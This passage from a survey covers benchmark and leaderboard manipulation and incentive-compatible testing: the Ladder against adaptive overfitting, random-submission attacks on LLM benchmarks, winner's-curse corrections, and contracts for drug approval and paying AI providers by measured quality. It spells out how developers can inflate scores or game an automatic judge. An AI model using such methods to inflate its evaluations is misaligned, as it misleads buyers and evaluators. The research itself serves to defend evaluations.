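The correction also uses what developers know about their own models. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error among the corrected scores is never greater than the largest error among the fitted scores. Smaller errors can still grow. For example, if a model with a true score of 1200 has a fitted score of 1185, the correction lowers the model its developer ranked below it to 1185, even if that model's fitted score of 1190 was exactly right. In the simulations, the overall order was still closer to the truth on all six leaderboards, often by tens of swaps between neighboring models.

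### When developers rank their own models wrongly

A developer may not know which of its models is better. If it ranks a weak model above a strong one, the strong model's score stays too low however many votes arrive. In the simulations, moderate mistakes did little harm. You-Rank-We-Rank lost its advantage in accuracy only when correcting the developers' rankings would have taken about as many swaps as there were models, about 300. Developers can also use private testing to learn the right order, as long as votes from those tests don't count toward the public ranking.

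A developer can sometimes gain by deliberately ranking its models in the wrong order. Suppose a company has a closed model and a very slightly weaker open one. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open model will win the open-model leaderboard if it scores 1210. With the noise from the table, that happens half the time if the company ranks the open model first, but only a quarter of the time if it ranks the open model second, because then both models need favorable noise.

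Hays and colleagues offer two variants that reduce these problems. One enforces the developer's order only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate two models, they determine the order, so the final ranking is right even if the developer was wrong. The other variant applies the correction separately on each leaderboard, so a closed model can't pull down an open one on the leaderboard for open models. A developer who enters one copy of each model then does best by ranking them honestly, however few votes there are. But the platform has to define every leaderboard explicitly, and two models may appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

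All these guarantees assume that developers submit everything before the voting starts. On a live leaderboard like Arena, a developer could enter a clone, watch its score, rank the next clone above it, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. The guarantees also assume honest votes, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can manipulate the votes.

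### Repeated submissions to a hidden test set

In a contest with a hidden test set, a team can submit many times, and each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could use these scores to climb the rankings without knowing anything about the problem. The team submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that scored better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would be right about 61% of the time on the hidden test, but only 50% of the time on new questions.

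Contest hosts such as Kaggle limit how often teams can submit, and they keep part of the test data for a final ranking. This protects the final result but not the public leaderboard during the contest. Blum and Hardt protect the public leaderboard by telling teams less. Their method, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its error on the hidden test set.
2. Compare this with the team's best published error so far.
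3. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old best result again.

Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and a team's best published error is 20%. If the team submits a model with an error of 19.4%, it sees 20% again, while an error of 18.7% appears as 19%. Each published improvement has to be about a point or more, so a team can get only about 100 of them, even if it submits a million times. The team learns nothing from its other submissions except that they weren't clear improvements.

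On an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden answers, the error in the best published score after k submissions can grow like √(k/n). The Ladder keeps it, with high probability, to at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Increasing k from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but raises the Ladder's bound by less than 30%. Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k/n), even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance, because the best of many scores always includes some luck.

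Choosing the margin is difficult in practice, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. In an experiment with 4,000 hidden answers, the random-submission attack strongly inflated the score on a Kaggle-style leaderboard but had only a small effect on theirs.

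They also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, which had 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few teams in the top ten changed places, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents inflated scores, because the original leaderboard had hardly any inflation to remove.

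A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which removes the need to know who owns which account.

The Ladder may also explain why researchers have reused some test sets for years without much harm. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

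### When users choose what counts

This explanation is weaker for benchmarks with several criteria. One user may care mostly about coding and another about translation, and each way of weighting the criteria produces a different ranking. A submission may set a record in one ranking without improving on the best score in another, so developers have many more chances to learn something about the hidden test from the leaderboard.

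Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how much test data a designer needs to report the best score correctly after k submissions, under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the amount grows only like log k. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, which takes only about log k criteria, up to a constant factor. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The amount still reaches the order of √k even if the leaderboard names only the winner and shows no scores.

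One remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new result only if, under at least one permitted set of weights on the criteria, it beats all earlier results by a margin. It also adds random noise to its comparisons and to the results it keeps. A designer can reduce the data needed by restricting the weights, for example by letting users compare models on only one criterion at a time, but then some users can't get the comparison they need.

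Allouah and Duchi tested an attack like the one on the Kaggle-style leaderboard against four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a program that used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. The attacker then combined the rules that had scored well into a final submission. They compared two kinds of feedback. One revealed the overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

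The table shows how often the final submission ranked first on the reused test questions but not on questions held back for checking.

| Benchmark | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final submission never ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring each published result to improve by more than half a percentage point lowered the rates on HELM Capabilities to 8% and 67%, but larger margins can hide real progress.

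These attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than a normal developer would make. Limiting submissions would make such attacks harder. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### Correcting the winner's score

Even if every developer enters once and learns nothing from earlier scores, the published winner has probably been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size with a method called RULER, which needs only the existing results for each task.

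The main example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries. RULER draws 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the entries on those tasks. It then measures how far the winner's score on this sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, it averages the excess and scales it down to allow for the smaller samples. The resulting correction of 0.9 percentage points lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

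That correction is small, but the leaders were also close together. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. RULER puts 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test can't reliably determine. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group.

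To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average overstatement from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

Showing the uncertainty in ranks may also reduce the reward for a lucky entry. Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's rank. If buyers treated models with overlapping ranges as tied, a developer would benefit less from a clone that gained three places by chance. But Arena still gives every model a unique rank, and a company can advertise first place.

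RULER corrects only for chance in the choice of tasks. It can't account for variants that a developer tested but never published, or for submissions that were tuned using earlier scores. If a company tests twenty models in private and submits only the one with the highest score, RULER treats that model as the only one tested and corrects too little.

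## Approval tests and payments that deter weak claims

Even a company that submits one product, once, can profit from a lucky pass if the reward is large enough. The reward might be a license to sell a drug, a contract to supply software or a payment for each good answer. To keep weak products out, the designer has to ensure that anyone whose product doesn't work would expect to lose money by trying.

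### When a useless product is worth testing

A false positive is a useless product that passes the test. The significance level is the chance that a useless product passes.

Suppose a company pays C to run a test, and approval is worth R. If the product passes with probability q, the company's expected profit is qR − C. For a useless product, q is the significance level, so testing it loses money on average when

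significance level < C/R.

This condition comes from *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), which shows that a regulator can keep out companies with undesirable products by committing to a test at level C/R.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a trial that costs $10 million and uses the common 5% significance level. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect $5 million in revenue, so it loses $5 million on average after paying for the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million in revenue and a profit of $40 million. To make the trial unprofitable for that company, the significance level has to be below the trial's cost divided by the value of approval (C/R), which is now 1%. At a level of 0.5%, the company would again lose $5 million on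 average.

The $1 billion prize would also make approval at the 5% level much less informative. If useless drugs are 20 times as common as effective ones, and an effective drug passes 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

A significance level can also be stricter than necessary. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, any level below 20% deters companies from testing useless drugs. In a simple case where the true effect is as large as the typical error in measuring it, raising the level from 5% to just under 20% increases an effective drug's chance of passing from 26% to about 56%.

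### What counts as the cost of a drug trial

Bates and colleagues applied the condition to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules, assuming a total trial cost of $50 million. The table shows a company's expected profit from testing a placebo.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
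|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials must succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial must succeed at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials must succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. The table leaves out lawsuits, reluctant insurers and damage to the company's reputation, all of which make selling a placebo less profitable.

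Other estimates of the allowable significance level are much higher. Tetenov calculates about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. Hossain and colleagues find that 5% is about right for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines with typical revenues. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, they would allow between 10% and 20%.

The estimates differ partly because they count different costs. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, and put the median fixed cost of a cancer drug at about $650 million. For a drug worth $10 billion, that gives a C/R of 6.5%, while a cost of $50 million gives 0.5%. The lower figure applies to a company that already has an abandoned drug candidate, because it has spent the research money and only has to pay for the trial. Bates and colleagues call the supply of such candidates "seemingly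 infinite", so a regulator worried about bluffing should use the lower cost.

Hossain and colleagues also let the company choose the size of its trial. A company with a useless drug does best with the smallest trial allowed, since extra patients cost money and make a lucky result less likely. A higher minimum therefore makes it more expensive to seek approval for a useless drug.

They proved that there is a critical level below which no useless product enters. Making the test stricter than that only keeps out more good products, so the regulator should never go below the critical level. The regulator may go above that level if missing a good product does enough harm to justify approving some useless ones.

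The failure rate among applicants can be misleading. Loosening the level may attract companies whose drugs are only slightly effective and often fail their trials. The share of submitted effective drugs that fail can then rise, even though the regulator misses fewer effective drugs overall.

One trial can also test several claims. If a $10 million trial tests 20 independent claims at the 5% level, and one success is enough for approval, a useless drug passes 64% of the time. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, shows that a stricter level is necessary if the cost stays the same however many claims the company tests, but not if the cost rises in proportion to their number.

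### Payments that grow with the evidence

To use the C/R rule, a regulator has to know what approval is worth to each company. Bates and colleagues avoid this by replacing the fixed prize with a license that limits the company's profit to

C × E,

where E is an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the product doesn't work. A company with a useless product therefore expects a license worth at most C, which only covers the cost of the trial. The reverse also holds, because any payment rule that never gives a useless product an expected profit must equal C times an e-value.

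For example, suppose the existing treatment cures half of all patients. The regulator starts with E = 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each patient the new drug cures, and multiplies it by 0.5 for each patient it doesn't. If the new drug is no better than the old one, the two factors average 1, so the expected value of E stays at 1. If the drug cures 15 of 20 patients, E is 13.7, and a $10 million trial earns a license for up to $137 million. With twice as many patients and the same cure rate, E would be 187.

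An ordinary test at the 5% level also fits this scheme, with E equal to 20 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails. The 5% level is therefore safe for a $10 million trial as long as the regulator limits the profit to $200 million.

Bates and colleagues recommend letting the company choose any e-value before the trial. If the company knows that its market is worth R and the trial costs C, its best choice is an all-or-nothing test at the level C/R. With a $1 billion market and a $10 million trial, it would choose a 1% test that pays 100 times the cost. A looser test would cap its profit below what the market is worth, and a stricter one would be harder to pass but allow more profit than the market could provide. The company therefore picks the right level without the regulator having to know R.

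The argument for this menu starts from the worst case, in which nearly every applicant has a useless product. In that case, any rule that lets those applicants profit does more harm than good, so the regulator should offer only rules that deter them. Of these rules, the full menu attracts the most companies with good products. It is also the best choice for society if the benefit of a good product grows in proportion to the license.

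The main obstacle for drugs is that the FDA doesn't limit profits. A buyer who pays a developer directly can more easily use a contract that limits them.

Companies may also want to stop a trial as soon as the results look good. With an ordinary test, checking after every patient and stopping at that point raises the chance of a false positive. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) solves this with a running measure that remains an e-value no matter when the company stops. The running product of 1.5s and 0.5s has this property.

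The regulator can also pay at milestones. If a product is useless, the chance that the running measure ever reaches a given level a is at most 1/a. The regulator could allow $50 million of profit when the measure first reaches 10, and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. The developer of a useless product would then have an expected payout of at most $5 million from each milestone, or $10 million in total, which is the cost of the trial.

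### Companies that aren't sure

The C/R rule deters a company that knows its product is useless, but most companies only suspect that theirs is. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, so the rule sets the level at 1%. If an effective drug passes 80% of the time, a company that is 99% sure its drug is useless still has a 1.8% chance of approval. That chance is worth $18 million, more than the trial costs, so the company runs the trial. If only companies like this one apply, 55% of the approved drugs will be useless.

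Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, use a company's decision to enter as evidence of what it believes. If the level s is below C/R and the company cares only about expected profit, the share of approvals that go to useless products is at most

s × (R − C) / [(1 − s) × C].

In the example, this limit is 100% at a level of 1%, about 50% at 0.5% and about 10% at 0.1%. The regulator therefore needs a level about ten times as strict as C/R to guarantee that at least 90% of approvals are sound.

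Companies that dislike risk need better odds before they apply, so the regulator can give the same guarantee with a looser level. It can also loosen the level if useless products would earn less after approval, for instance because customers soon notice they don't work. But a regulator that underestimates companies' dislike of risk may set a level so strict that nobody applies.

A single level is also inefficient when some companies have much better prospects than others. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, design menus from which companies choose according to their private beliefs. Suppose approval is worth $100 million under either of these contracts:

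| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $22 million | $10 million |
| Chance that a useless product passes | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that a working product passes | 80% | 60% |
| Expected profit if the product has a 30% chance of being useless | $35.5 million | $32.3 million |
| Expected profit if it has an 80% chance of being useless | −$2 million | $2.8 million |

The confident company pays more for the lenient test, and the doubtful one chooses the strict test. Their choices reveal their beliefs, much as a proper scoring rule does, and the same kind of convex curve describes every menu that works. Shi and colleagues proved that such a menu can match the error rates of a regulator who knows each company's beliefs. This costs almost no more than offering everyone the same contract, but the regulator has to control the cost and the reward as well as the test.

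### Honest claims about the size of an effect

Buyers often want to know how well a product works, but a contract that deters useless products can still reward exaggeration. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows this for payments proportional to the likelihood ratio, a standard e-value that compares how well the claimed effect and no effect explain the data. If the true effect is μ, the claimed effect is m and the noise has variance 1, the expected payment is proportional to e^(mμ). When the product works (μ > 0), this grows with m, so the developer has an incentive to claim as large an effect as possible.

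A developer who is allowed to state the amount of noise can also profit by understating it. Suppose a product has no effect, but its developer claims an effect of 1 and reports a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 1. The expected payment is then about 400 times the cost of the test.

Ramdas's remedy is to reward results that are close to the claim and subtract the same reward for results close to zero. A simple payment of this kind is

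C × [1 + k(x − m) − k(x)], with k(u) = e^(−u²/2),

where x is the result of the experiment. For a true effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected payments as multiples of C are:

| Claimed effect | Likelihood ratio | Closeness to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| 1 (true) | 2.72 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.71 |

Honesty is the developer's best strategy under the second payment for any variance, so the developer doesn't need to know how noisy the experiment will be. A developer who claims an effect of 1 for a useless product expects to get back only 84% of the cost. An honest claim earns little profit here, but Ramdas shows how to add a reward that grows with the evidence and doesn't depend on the claim.

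The proofs require the developer to make the claim before an experiment that the buyer can verify. They also assume a fixed cost and a developer who cares only about the expected payment. They do not protect against falsified data.

### Paying for machine learning by measured quality

An AI developer can decide how much effort to put into a model, whereas a drug company can't change whether its drug works once the trial begins. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the developer has a reason to spend less on training data.

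Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, study a buyer who tests the finished classifier on held-out data and pays according to its accuracy. Under plausible conditions, the contract that needs the smallest budget pays a fixed sum if accuracy reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. When the developer chooses between a small and a large data set, the payment has to be at least

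extra cost of the large data set / increase in the chance of passing.

If the large data set costs $40,000 more and raises the chance of passing from 40% to 90%, the buyer has to offer $80,000. A bigger test that separates the two classifiers better, with chances of passing of 15% and 95%, lowers the payment to $50,000.

Saig and colleagues tested such contracts on recorded learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. Their main example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Across the learning methods and accuracy targets they tried, a threshold contract was optimal in more than 85% of cases, and simple contracts generally cost less than 1% more than the best possible ones.

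Buyers usually have to estimate the learning curve from a small sample of their own. Underestimating the accuracy that more data would bring made the result only gradually worse, but overestimating it even slightly made accuracy collapse, because the threshold was too high to be worth attempting and the developer used the smallest data set available. Setting the threshold a little too low is therefore safer.

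*Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the buyer may not know how accurate any model could be on the task. Low payments can lead developers to decline a hard task, while high payments for an easy one can lead them to collect too little data.

Buyers of generated text usually pay per token, a short piece of text, and can't see which model produced it. The provider can therefore save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for each response according to an automatic quality score. Since buyers rarely know a provider's costs, the contract has to work for any costs up to a known limit.

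They calculated contracts that would make the largest model the provider's most profitable choice, using Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). For programming tasks graded pass or fail, not knowing the exact costs raised the necessary payment by 14.9% on the MBPP benchmark and 14.7% on HumanEval. MBPP has easier problems but needed higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together, which made it harder to tell which model had written the answer.

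For conversation, the paper used GPT-4's scores, from 1 to 10, for answers on the benchmark MT-Bench. The lowest expected payment that worked rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, or 15%, when the buyer didn't know the exact costs. A buyer who wanted to keep the largest possible payment low could pay nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and a bonus for the best. The largest payment then rose from $6.16 to $6.63, or about 8%, although the paper gives the increase as 1.7%.

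These are calculations from benchmark data, and no provider had to respond to a real contract. They also assume that the provider chooses only which model to run. If the provider can train a cheap model to score well with the judge, it will be paid for that too.

### What an AI approval test would need

The proofs about approval apply to any product, but the estimates of real costs and prizes all concern drugs. The pay-for-quality results concern AI directly, but they cover payments, not permission to sell a model. Applying the approval results to AI requires conditions that are easier to meet in a clinical trial than in an AI evaluation.

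To deter weak claims, each test has to cost the developer a substantial amount. If a benchmark costs $10,000 to run and approval is worth $10 million, the cost is only 0.1% of the reward. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would have to cost more than $500,000 to deter a developer with a useless model. The evaluator could charge a fee to make up the difference, but this would also keep out small developers who have good models but can't afford to risk the fee.

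The evaluator also needs to know, or be able to limit, how much approval is worth to the developer. This is realistic for a buyer who sets the whole payment in a contract. It is much harder for an evaluator who issues a public certificate, because the certificate may bring the developer investment and customers that the evaluator never sees.

Each attempt should require full payment and fresh test data. If a developer pays once and can then retry for free, a useless model has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts at the 1% level. Charging the full price for every attempt solves this, because each attempt with a useless model then loses money on average. The data must be fresh because a useless model trained on the test questions may be almost certain to pass, even at the 1% level.
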